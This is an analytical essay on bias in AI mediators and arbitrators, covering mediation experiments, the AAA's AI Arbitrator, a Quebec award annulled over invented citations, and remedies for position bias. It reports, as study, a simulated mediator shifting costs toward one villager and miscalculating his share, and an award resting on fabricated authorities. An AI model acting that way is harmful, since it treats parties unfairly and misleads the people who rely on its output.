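A series of experiments by Hale, Gratch and colleagues comes closer to measuring outcomes. All use the same role-played dispute. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey online and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller believes the buyer misread the listing and has refused a refund. Each has posted a negative review of the other. They have to settle the refund, both reviews and any apologies.

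Hale, Kim and colleagues tested GPT on recorded disputes in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (2025) and extended the work in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (March 2026). GPT-4 read 1,782 recorded disputes one exchange at a time and rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. Its average rating was 5.5 in disputes that ended without agreement and 3.2 in those that settled. When 106 online workers each compared a message from GPT-4 with one from a novice human mediator, 71 chose GPT-4's. The workers rated timing, justification and the likely effect on settlement, but not whether the message treated buyer and seller evenly.

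The extended study also included 98 live disputes with novice human mediators. Afterward, GPT-4o read each one and marked where it would have stepped in. In the half of the disputes where the human's timing was closer to the model's, 11% ended without agreement, compared with 29% in the other half. Hale and colleagues take this to suggest that models could mediate well. But a calm dispute gives both the human and the model little reason to step in, so their timing would match, and the parties would probably have settled anyway. Buyers and sellers rated the mediator separately, but those ratings can't show whether GPT-4o is biased, because it didn't take part in the disputes.

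*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) then put a model mediator into live disputes. In each dispute, a person played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. Of the 164 disputes, 55 had a model mediator, 50 had a human mediator hired through the same online platform and 59 had none. The model mediator used GPT-5 mini to follow the conversation and decide when to step in, and GPT-5 to write the messages.

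Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among four goals by how much each mattered. Sellers earned $3.50 plus up to $3.00 more, depending on how many of these points the deal gave them. Human mediators could earn an extra $1.50 to $3.00 if the parties agreed, and the amount rose with the share of the possible joint benefit that the deal achieved. Nobody received a bonus if either side walked away.

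Both kinds of mediator had essentially the same instructions and could see how each side had divided its points. This is a large advantage over ordinary mediation, where the parties may hide or exaggerate what they want. This information also lets a mediator favor one side, because it shows which demands the other side would give up most easily.

The parties walked away from 47% of disputes with a model mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance. The model seemed to calm the sellers, whose negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1 after its messages. It did not fall significantly after human mediators' messages. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotions, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings of anger and hardly at all with human ratings of fear.

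The model also suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides' priorities differed enough to leave room for a trade, deals reached with the model tended to have a higher joint value, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

### What the buyer and the seller each gained

Hale and Gratch do not report the buyer's and the seller's average points under each kind of mediator. The earlier experiments had no model mediator in a live dispute. The series therefore does not measure whether a model mediator favors buyers or sellers.

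The results closest to a test of one-sided bias come from a regression that tests whether the model's advantage over human mediators grows as the two sides have more room to trade. The effect was significant for the seller's points (estimate 0.39, p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (estimate 0.27, p = 0.16). The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.19 for each estimate, so the gap between the estimates is smaller than the uncertainty in either one and does not show that the model favored sellers. The researchers had also rescaled the points to an average of zero before the analysis, which removes any overall gap between the two sides.

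Joint value doesn't show how much each side benefits, and the difference can be large. The buyer's fixed priorities were 57 points for a refund, 16 for removing the seller's review, 14 for keeping its own review and 13 for an apology. The sellers' average priorities were 38.9 points for avoiding a refund, 30.3 for removing the buyer's review, 15.7 for keeping their own and 15.1 for an apology. The table uses these figures to value four possible deals. In all four, the buyer removes its review and both sides apologize. Neither side loses points by apologizing.

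| Refund | Seller's review | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Removed | 86.0 | 45.4 | 131.4 |
| Full | Stays | 70.0 | 61.1 | 131.1 |
| Partial | Removed | 57.5 | 64.9 | 122.4 |
| None | Removed | 29.0 | 84.3 | 113.3 |

The first two deals have almost the same joint value, but choosing the first moves about 16 points from the seller to the buyer. A mediator that always steered the parties toward the first deal would favor buyers with no visible effect on the joint score.

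A mediator that aims for the highest joint value would also push for a full refund, because the buyer values getting the money back more than the average seller values keeping it. Hale and Gratch print two of the model's trade-off suggestions, which contain four options in total. In every option, the seller gives a full refund, a partial refund or store credit. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, and whether such a pattern would count as bias is debatable. Mediators can properly consider what each party wants, but how much the buyer wants a refund doesn't show whether the listing was accurate.

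Separate averages would still have been hard to interpret, because one side was always a model and the other always a person. If buyers had done better, the reason could have been the buyer's role, GPT-4o's bargaining skill or a preference for model-written text like the one Laurito and colleagues found with product descriptions.

### When one party will not give way

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models to play the mediator and all the parties. Their system, AgentMediation, generated more than 14,000 simulated mediations from 330 real civil disputes in a database released by China's Supreme People's Court. The parties state their claims, and the mediator proposes a solution based on the established facts. The parties then bargain, for up to five rounds in the standard setting, before the mediator makes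 a final proposal. The mediation succeeds only if every party accepts it.

The researchers could assign one of five strategies to one party chosen at random or to all parties. Two of the strategies are competing, in which a party puts its own interests first, and accommodating, in which it puts the others' interests first. The table shows the results for two models, with satisfaction on a scale of 0 to 100.

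| Strategy | DeepSeek-V3: success | DeepSeek-V3: satisfaction | GLM-4-Plus: success | GLM-4-Plus: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 54.8 | 71% | 66.9 |
| One party accommodating | 88% | 54.2 | 79% | 68.6 |
| All parties accommodating | 97% | 53.4 | 75% | 68.0 |
| One party competing | 29% | 43.2 | 42% | 58.5 |
| All parties competing | 11% | 35.0 | 18% | 53.1 |

With DeepSeek, one competing party reduced the success rate from 82% to 29%. One accommodating party raised it to 88% and barely changed average satisfaction.

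These figures do not show whether the mediator offset the difference between the parties or amplified it. Chen and colleagues averaged satisfaction over all the parties in a dispute, so the average would stay the same if an accommodating party's satisfaction fell from 55 to 45 and its opponent's rose from 55 to 65. The failed mediations are just as ambiguous. The mediator may have refused to reward the competing party, which then rejected the proposal, or it may have offered that party generous terms that the others rejected. The comparisons also include no unmediated negotiations, which would show how much the competing party could have gained without a mediator.

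Legal experts compared 20 of the simulations with versions of the same mediations written by other experts. They preferred the human version for the mediator's awareness of fairness in five cases and the simulation in two, and called the rest ties. They preferred the simulation for how the mediator declared its neutrality at the start in five cases, and never preferred the human version. The numbers are small, but the results suggest that announcing neutrality and treating the parties fairly are separate skills.

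### Who paid for the dead sheep

One simulated case shows how a mediator could reward the party that concedes most slowly. Zhang, a farmer, lost 34 sheep worth about 50,000 yuan after they ate chemically treated corn that Jiang had left under a tarp outside his shed. Jian, another villager, was watching the flock in return for help with his planting. The table shows how much of the loss each man would bear, in yuan.

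| Party | His own opening position | Mediator's first proposal | Mediator's final proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang (owner) | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Jian (watching the sheep) | 10,000 | 25,000 | 23,500 |
| Jiang (owner of the corn) | 1,000 | 15,000 | 6,500 |

The mediator based its first proposal on each man's fault and finances. Jiang then offered 2,000 yuan and raised his offer in small steps. From the second round on, the mediator suggested figures between Jiang's latest offer and the amount the others expected from him. By the end, Jiang's payment had fallen by more than half and Zhang's share of the loss had doubled.

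The mediator also made an arithmetic mistake that hurt Zhang. At one point it proposed that Jian cover 45% of the loss, Jiang pay 5,000 yuan and Zhang absorb 15%, which adds up to only 70% of the loss. It stated that total compensation would be 27,500 yuan, which would leave Zhang with 45% of the loss, not 15%. Zhang continued to bargain as if he were accepting 15%, and the final proposal set his share at 40%.

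Chen and colleagues present this case as neutral mediation that leads to a balanced resolution. The final terms may be defensible, since Jiang had little money and had wrapped the corn on his own property. But the mediator knew about the wrapping when it first proposed 15,000 yuan, and no new evidence about fault emerged during the bargaining. The main change was in what each man said he would accept. A single case can't show how often this happens, but the researchers could test it by making Jiang the competing party in one run and Jian in another, then comparing what each man pays under the final proposals.

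### The missing experiment

*ProMediate* (2025), a framework for testing AI mediators in group negotiations, lists preferential treatment of some participants as an open problem. The jersey dispute would be suitable for studying this problem if people played both sides. The experimenter would randomly choose who plays the buyer, who plays the seller and who writes first. She would give half of the pairs a model mediator and record each side's points separately. An exact swap test isn't possible in live conversation, so random assignment over many disputes would have to replace it.

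The group without a mediator is necessary because one role may be stronger to begin with. If B and S are the average points of buyers and sellers, the mediator's effect on the gap between them is:

shift toward the buyer = (B − S with the mediator) − (B − S without the mediator)

Suppose buyers average 40 points and sellers 35 without a mediator, and 52 and 37 with one. The buyers' lead grows from 5 points to 15, a shift of 10. Both sides are better off, and joint value rises from 75 to 89, but buyers get 12 of the 14 extra points. This mediator would look successful in a study that reported only joint value.

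A shift toward one role could be legitimate, for example if the buyer has the better case and the mediator helps both sides recognize it. Speaking order has no bearing on who has the better case, so if the experimenter replaced buyer and seller in the formula with first and second speaker, any reliable shift would be bias. This would finally test, in a model mediator, Cobb and Rifkin's argument about the first story in human mediation.

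The experiment would have to be larger than previous ones. If the gap between the two sides' points has a standard deviation of 40, which is only a guess, detecting a 10-point shift four times out of five would take about 250 disputes in each group. With 55 per group, about as many as Hale and Gratch had, the shift would have to be about 21 points. Walk-aways complicate the analysis because both sides score zero. The experimenter should therefore also report the gap among settled disputes, although the mediator may change which disputes settle.

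Comparing a model's proposals with past settlements is an easier but weaker check for bias. On the Kluwer Mediation Blog, a practitioner describes giving a model the papers from 12 anonymized disputes. After the practitioner had carefully refined the prompts, the model proposed a figure within 10% of the real settlement every time. Such errors can still amount to bias if most of them favor the same side. With 12 disputes, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The comparison would show whether the model favors claimants more than the human process did, but it could not detect a bias that both share.

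## The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

Language models now draft awards in real arbitrations. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution, began offering an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes. At launch, the service was available only for two-party cases with no evidence beyond documents, according to the association's announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that this excludes disputes that depend on whether a witness is credible.

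The AI Arbitrator summarizes the parties' submissions, analyzes the issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite the draft, and signs every award. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties consent to "a preliminary decision" by the system. The association's website, *AI Arbitrator*, states that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own". The two statements are compatible, but a bias toward one party in the preliminary decision would reach the final award unless the human arbitrator noticed and corrected it.

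No published evidence shows that the AI Arbitrator favors either side. The risks at each step of the procedure are inferences from the rules and from experiments on other models.

### Consent and the written submissions

The claimant opens a case online with a short description of the dispute and pays $2,500. That is more than the decorator wanted for painting the flat, so a better example for this service is a larger invented case in which a roofing contractor claims $80,000 and the building's owner refuses to pay because the roof leaks.

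The owner has ten business days to agree to the procedure. If she declines, the contractor gets its fee back, and any existing agreement to use the association leads to an ordinary arbitration instead. An owner who distrusts the system can therefore avoid it, but she needs some idea of how it decides cases to make that choice well. A contractor that has been through twenty such cases may have noticed whether the awards tend to favor contractors, but an owner with a single dispute can't know this unless results are published separately for owners and contractors.

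Once the owner agrees, the contractor submits its arguments and evidence. The owner then has ten business days to answer, and the contractor has another ten to reply. The owner gets a second submission only if she files a counterclaim, which costs $2,500, and that submission can address only the counterclaim. Without a counterclaim, the contractor writes the first and last of the three submissions.

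Courts often use the same order, usually because the claimant has the burden of proof, but with a language model this order could add to position bias. Some models favor the party listed first and others the party listed last. The contractor could benefit from either preference because its submissions come first and last, with the owner's only submission between them. This is uncertain because the experiments on order generally gave each side one text. The rules also fix only the order of filing, so the software may present the submissions to the model in a different order. No later step directly checks for an order effect, though the human arbitrator could partly guard against it by reading the owner's submission first.

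Unequal skill in argument could matter too. The procedure has no hearing, and both the system and the human arbitrator consider only the submissions. If the owner leaves out her best photograph of the leak, no arbitrator will discover it by questioning her. But a written procedure also hides the parties' accents and appearance, which might influence an arbitrator at a hearing.

### Correcting the summary

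The parties check the system's work twice. Each party first confirms or edits the system's account of that party's claims, exhibits and legal authorities. The system then summarizes the whole case, with a timeline, and both parties can comment on the summary for the human arbitrator.

These checks should catch plain mistakes, such as a wrong completion date. They are less likely to catch uneven emphasis, such as a summary that presents the contractor's account as fact and the owner's as allegation. If every statement is accurate, neither party has an error to report. A lawyer would probably object to the wording and might use the comments to argue the case further. An owner without a lawyer might approve the summary.

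Mayer Brown describes the step as a response to the common complaint that the judge or arbitrator did not properly understand a party's evidence or arguments. But a party can confirm that the system understood her and still lose because the analysis that follows is biased against her.

### The analysis and the draft award

The rules describe the human arbitrator as reviewing a draft award, but according to the American Arbitration Association's website, the arbitrator is involved before the system drafts it. The arbitrator first edits the system's summary of the key issues and can then comment on its analysis of those issues.

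Early involvement matters because the wording of an issue can favor one side. "Has the contractor shown that it installed the roof properly?" puts the burden on the contractor, while "Has the owner shown that bad workmanship caused the leak?" puts it on the owner. An arbitrator can correct the question more easily before the system builds several pages of reasoning on it.

A preference for the better writer or for a position would probably do the most damage in the analysis, where the model weighs one party's arguments against the other's. The parties don't see the analysis or the draft award, so they can't point out a lopsided passage, and the human arbitrator is the only safeguard.

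The draft can also propose a sum of money, which could influence how much the arbitrator awards. If the evidence on the roof supports any award from $40,000 to $60,000, an arbitrator who would have chosen $45,000 without a draft may see no reason to change one that proposes $58,000. Over many cases, drafts that propose sums near the top of the supported range would favor contractors.

The arbitrator also has little time, as the award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* criticizes the association for publishing no firm guidance on how deeply the human must review the submissions and the draft. According to that article, the human is appointed after the parties comment, whereas the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) places the appointment before the case summary. An arbitrator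 appointed earlier has more time to read the submissions and form a view before seeing the system's account of them.

After the award, the parties can ask the arbitrator to fix clerical errors and miscalculations but not to reconsider the decision. They also agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses in any later lawsuit. A losing party who suspected that the arbitrator had signed the draft without reading it would therefore have trouble proving it.

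### What the association has disclosed

The association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). According to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*, the association developed it with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consulting firm McKinsey, and construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback through repeated rounds of testing.

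Best Lawyers asks which cases the association used and who won them. The answers would help show whether the training introduced a bias, but they would not settle it, because contractors who won most of the awards may have had stronger cases. But a model that learns from arbitrators' reasoning can also learn their biases, as may have happened with judges' sentences in the Chinese experiment. Arbitration awards are generally confidential, so outsiders would find it hard to check the training material for bias.

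The American Arbitration Association has published little about its AI arbitrator's test results. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* reports that cases in early testing finished 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less, and describes a committee that oversees compliance, ethics and the model's outputs. Its February 2026 post about oversight, *AI Arbitrator*, says the association evaluates the system's performance partly to "identify potential bias", but gives no method or results. The association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* describes engineered prompts, a defined set of source material and continuous monitoring, but also gives no figures on bias.

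None of these documents reports a test that swapped the parties' order or roles, and neither do the rules or the launch announcement. The association may have run such a test without publishing it. Its website also lists a separate technical overview of the system.

The association could fairly easily test whether the order of submissions affects the AI arbitrator's drafts, because the cases consist entirely of documents and it could rerun closed files with the respondent's submission first. It could also compare past drafts with the final awards. If human arbitrators who changed the amount lowered it three times as often as they raised it, the drafts would probably favor claimants. The association could not use this comparison to detect bias that the arbitrators shared or overlooked.

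### More kinds of dispute, and a simulator

In its launch announcement, the American Arbitration Association promised to extend the service to other industries and higher-value claims, and later to disputes with several parties or across borders. It now offers the service for commercial as well as construction cases, but still only for two-party disputes decided on documents alone. The disclosed training figure covers construction awards, so it is little evidence of how evenly the system treats a supplier and a retailer. Cross-border cases would add the parties' countries and languages, which have affected other models' answers.

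In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a nonbinding prediction of how an arbitrator might decide a dispute. It uses "the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator", but the other party does not take part and no human arbitrator issues an award. In its June 2026 explanation, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, the association warns readers not to confuse the two tools.

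The American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* page calls the tool "Neutral by Design" because the user submits both sides' arguments. This is a weak guarantee, because a contractor, for example, doesn't have all of the owner's evidence and may not argue the owner's case as well as its own. If the Simulator then predicts an easy win, the contractor may turn down a fair settlement. Users have some reason to be honest, since a flattering prediction is of little use to them.

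The Simulator could also affect real arbitrations. If it responds to writing as the AI Arbitrator does, the contractor could try several versions of its submission and file the most successful one. This would give it an advantage over an owner who had never used the tool. The size of the advantage would depend on how easily the AI Arbitrator is persuaded. Suttle and Lillis measured this in other models, but the association's published documents include no such measurement for the AI Arbitrator.

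### The award set aside in Quebec

The Quebec Superior Court considered how far an arbitrator can rely on AI in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a case unconnected with the association's system. On April 22, 2026, it annulled the award because the arbitrator had relied on invented legal authorities. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning.

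In the arbitration described in Mondaq's *When AI Hallucinates The Law*, a housing provider claimed C$1,225,000 from a health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the notice of dispute had missed a 90-day deadline. His award cited an untraceable article, four nonexistent court decisions and a real decision that was irrelevant to the point. Neither side had raised these authorities in the arbitration, according to Mondaq's *Delegating To AI*. The housing provider discovered the problem when it tried to look them up.

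According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the court rejected the challengers' first ground, a violation of public policy, because an arbitrator's error of law does not justify annulment. The court accepted their second ground, that the arbitrator had not followed the applicable procedure.

Mondaq's Chinese-language commentary *人工智能“幻觉”导致仲裁裁决撤销* gives the reasoning in more detail. Parties choose arbitrators for their expertise and judgment, and writing reasons forces arbitrators to test their decisions. They therefore can't hand that task to another person or a program. In this case, the false citations were the only legal authorities supporting the arbitrator's conclusion, and the judge inferred from them that he had delegated part of his role and failed to check the result. A comment posted under the arbitrator's name below Droit-inc's *Hallucinations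 juridiques* (2026) disputes this and says he wrote the entire award alone.

The court did not prohibit arbitrators from using AI, and it said that a false citation does not automatically void an award. A court has to consider the nature of the breach and its effect on both the integrity of the proceedings and the result.

In the reported judgment, the court annulled the award without deciding whether the arbitrator or his software was impartial, and neither ground for annulment alleged favoritism. The false authorities supported the health authority's position, but that doesn't show a general bias toward health authorities or respondents. Gowling WLG connects the ruling to the right to be heard, which is separate from impartiality because an arbitrator can read everything both parties submit and still favor one of them.

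### Who has to be impartial

Courts can also annul an award over doubts about an arbitrator's impartiality. *Vento Motorcycles, Inc. v. United Mexican States* (Plotkin, 2026) describes how Ontario's Court of Appeal annulled an award because of justifiable doubts about one member of a three-person tribunal.

The American Arbitration Association's rules for AI-led cases place the duty of impartiality on the human arbitrator. The AI Arbitrator selects that person from the association's roster, and the person must disclose any bias, financial interest or relationship that might reasonably raise doubts. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association removes the human arbitrator and the AI Arbitrator selects another. The rules provide no similar way to object to the AI Arbitrator itself. The parties can withdraw the case if both agree, but a party who benefits from the AI Arbitrator's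 bias has no reason to agree.

A losing party could argue that a human arbitrator who adopts a draft biased toward one side has not decided impartially, even if the arbitrator has no personal bias. The Quebec judgment doesn't settle that argument, and a single award would rarely be enough to prove it. The party would need something like a swap test of the system, or the drafts and awards from many cases.

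The argument that won in Quebec would probably be weaker against the AI Arbitrator. The Quebec court enforced the parties' choice of a human decision-maker, but parties who use the association's service agree in advance to an AI draft. They also agree to human review, so an arbitrator who signed the draft without reading it would still violate the agreed procedure.

Checking citations would not solve the problem of bias, because a draft that favors the contractor can cite only real cases and quote them correctly. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), the association's general guidance from March 2025 requires arbitrators to check AI output against primary sources and to keep complete control of the decision. Such checks would have exposed the invented authorities in Quebec, but Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect overreliance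 on AI without such obvious errors.

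## Which remedies remove which bias

An arbitration service that finds a bias in its model can run each dispute more than once, switch to a stronger model, add more models, change the instructions, edit what the parties submit or have a person check the result. How well a remedy works depends mostly on where the bias comes from. A bias toward the first statement comes from the layout of the prompt, which the service controls. But a model biased toward women or fluent writers favors them wherever their statements appear.

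### The two-order tie rule

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) proposed the best-known remedy for position bias, which is to have an LLM judge compare two answers twice, once in each order. An answer wins only if the judge picks it both times. If the two verdicts differ, the result is a tie.

The rule removes the average advantage of being listed first, because each party is listed first once and second once, and has to win both times. But it leaves some cases undecided. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs of very similar answers, it gave the same result in both orders 65% of the time, so the rule would have turned the other 35% into ties.

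A tie between two chatbot answers does little harm, but an arbitrator has to decide the case. Mistral Small had almost the same flip rate, 35.4%, on the legal disputes in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. At that rate, the rule would leave about 35 of every 100 disputes undecided. Across the 20 judges that Suttle and Lillis tested, the number would range from 11 to 58.

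The service then has to resolve the 35 undecided disputes, and the obvious methods cause new problems. Suppose claimants win 33 of the 65 decided disputes and respondents win 32. If the service rejects every undecided claim as unproven, respondents win 67 disputes out of 100, so the remedy for position bias ends up favoring respondents. Awarding half of each undecided claim would help claimants with weak cases. Sending the 35 disputes to a human arbitrator avoids both problems but loses much of the savings in time and money.

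Zheng and colleagues also suggested choosing the order at random, which takes less compute. Over many disputes, neither claimants nor respondents gain from their position. But in each of the 35 disputes where the outcome flips with the order, the random choice decides who wins.

The tie rule can also discard correct verdicts. *Judging the Judges* tested it on 200 comparisons in which one answer was clearly better but the other had superficial appeal. Accuracy fell by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points for three of the five models, because they often picked the better answer in one order but not the other. On ordinary comparisons, where people sometimes call a tie, the rule slightly raised every model's agreement with human votes. A dispute with one right answer is more like these 200 comparisons than the ordinary ones, so the rule may do more harm in arbitration than in grading chatbots.

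A more detailed prompt can reduce ties. Under the tie rule, Claude Sonnet 4 returned a tie in 32.8% of the ordinary comparisons. When the prompt also required it to reason step by step and score both answers on five criteria, the figure fell to 12.5%. But Suttle and Lillis found that judges with more reasoning usually flipped slightly more often, so a service can't assume that the same prompt would help with legal disputes.

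The swap test also needs real disputes, because a model given two copies of the same statement has nothing to choose between and may show no position bias. *Judging the Judges* tried identical chatbot answers and found almost no preference for either position, even though Claude often gave inconsistent verdicts on real comparisons. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges called every pair of identical plain texts a tie, but order affected their choices when only one text displayed citations.

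### Biases that travel with the party

The tie rule can't remove a bias that favors the same party in both orders. Suppose 100 disputes each set a man against a woman, and each side should win 50. If a model's bias gives women ten disputes that the men should win, women win 60, and the tie rule leaves all 100 verdicts unchanged, including the ten wrong ones.

The service could extend the rule by swapping the parties' genders as well as their order, much as Sharma and colleagues did to measure gender bias in personal conflicts. A party would then have to win in all four versions. This might work for a dispute over peeling paint, but it would fail when gender affects the facts, as in a claim about pregnancy discrimination. Countries are harder to swap because they differ in their treaties and armed forces. The service can't swap fluency at all, because giving each party the other's words would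 also give each party the other's case.

A service can't rerun a live mediation with the speaking order reversed, because by the end of the first session each party has heard the other's story and may have made an offer. The service can choose at random who speaks first, which evens out any advantage from speaking order over many mediations but doesn't remove it from each one. It can also ask both parties for a written account before either sees the other's.

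Order bias is easier to correct in the mediator's proposals than in the conversation. If a model proposes that the customer pay $1,300 when it reads one party's side first and $1,000 when it reads the other's first, the service can propose the average, $1,150. This cancels the effect of reading order on that proposal, but it can't undo the first speaker's influence on what the parties said earlier. Xu and colleagues made their second model debater more stubborn, but a mediator can't do that to the second party.

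### Stronger models

Stronger models generally flip their verdicts less often when the order of the options is reversed. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) audited eight LLM judges: four Qwen3 models of increasing size and four successive MiniMax releases. On 419 comparisons, reversing the order changed 32.0% of verdicts for the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax releases. Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.957. But the newest MiniMax release had the highest flip rate in its family, so updating a model doesn't necessarily make its verdicts more consistent.

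*PRIMEAPE* found larger differences among twelve judges. The share of verdicts that stayed the same after the order was swapped averaged 64.8%, and ranged from 31.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a little over half of the changed verdicts, the same position won both times. The rest involved a tie in one of the two orders.

Both studies had models rate texts rather than decide disputes, but the legal disputes in Suttle and Lillis show a similar pattern. The large commercial models flipped less often than the small ones.

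A strong model that changes fewer verdicts when the answers are swapped leaves fewer disputes exposed to position bias, but it may still favor one position in those disputes. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-5 kept 83.2% of its verdicts after the swap, but it chose whichever answer came second in both orders in 6.1% of comparisons and whichever came first in only 1.0%.

Using a more capable model is a less reliable remedy for biases tied to the party. Hu and colleagues found that neither newer nor larger models were consistently fairer when sentencing defendants in Chinese cases. Strong models can also strongly favor certain formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference of the five judges for text with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content.

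### Why more votes do not cancel a shared tilt

A panel of models can decide a dispute by majority vote, like a tribunal of three arbitrators. Voting helps when the members make different mistakes, because the majority can outvote the one that is wrong, but not when they all make the same mistake.

Yang and colleagues describe this with a beta-binomial model. Let p be the average chance that one vote is correct, and let ρ be the correlation between votes, where 0 means that their errors are independent and 1 means that they always coincide. Each case has its own chance, q, that a vote on it will be correct, and all K votes share that chance. The model draws q from a beta distribution:

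q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

The panel's accuracy is the probability that more than half of the K votes are correct. If ρ is close to 0, q is close to p for every case, so the votes are nearly independent. If ρ is close to 1, q is usually near 0 or 1, so the votes on a case are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong, and extra votes add little.

For panels of repeated votes by one judge, this model predicted accuracy on the 419 comparisons with a median error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points when assuming independence. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. Going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

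The same formula shows what happens to a tilt. Take disputes between a man and a woman in which the evidence is evenly balanced, and let p be the chance that a vote goes to the woman. A fair model would have a p of 0.5. Suppose this model has a p of 0.6 and that ρ is 2/3, close to the MiniMax figures. Then s is 0.5, and q follows a Beta(0.3, 0.2) distribution. With three votes:

chance that she gets all three = (0.3 × 1.3 × 2.3) / (0.5 × 1.5 × 2.5) = 0.478

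chance that she gets exactly two = (3 × 0.3 × 1.3 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 1.5 × 2.5) = 0.125

She wins the dispute in either case, so her chance of winning is 60.3%, almost the same as with one vote. The table compares this with a panel whose votes are independent.

| Number of votes | Woman wins, correlated votes (ρ = 2/3) | Woman wins, independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 60.3% | 64.8% |
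| 5 | 60.4% | 68.3% |

Taking the majority of several independent votes improves accuracy when each vote is more likely to be right than wrong, but it makes this bias worse because each vote is more likely to favor the woman. With 101 votes, she would win about 98% of these evenly balanced disputes.

Running a model several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common one for that pair. Eleven runs were enough for the majority verdict to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. A service could use this method to make an erratic model more consistent, but if the model favors one side, voting only makes it do so more predictably.

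Using models from different companies makes less difference than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human answers per question as the standard. He estimated how many independent votes would carry as much information as the panel's k votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between errors)

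Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others. Methods that gave more weight to the more accurate judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a panel of independent judges.

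More recent models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, combined GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each 91% to 93% accurate. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the panel's effective number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three strong models (91.5% against 93.3%), so more independence did not guarantee better decisions.

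These studies measured shared errors, not shared favoritism toward a party. Whether a mixed panel reduces bias depends on which side each member favors. Claude models favored the second-listed party in the legal disputes and Qwen3-8B favored the first, so combining them might partly cancel position bias. All four models that Sharma and colleagues tested favored women, so a panel of those four would probably favor women too.

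### Telling the model to be impartial

Most prompts for LLM judges include an instruction to be impartial. Zheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to avoid position bias, ignore length and not favor certain names, but its results were still inconsistent 35% of the time. Examples helped more than this instruction. With three sample judgments, covering a win for each side and a tie, GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. Zheng and colleagues warned that consistent verdicts are not necessarily accurate and that the examples could introduce new biases.

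Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested more specific instructions on three models, with 500 comparisons for each of seven biases. The ordinary prompt already told the model to avoid bias. One alternative named and described the bias before the model decided. Another had the model review its first verdict for that bias, then decide again. The table shows results for position bias and for authority bias, which the researchers tested by adding invented citations to wrong answers.

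| Model and bias | Ordinary prompt | Warning about the bias | Review of the first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, position (consistency) | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, position (consistency) | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B, position (consistency) | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, authority (accuracy) | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, authority (accuracy) | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
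| Gemma 4 26B, authority (accuracy) | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

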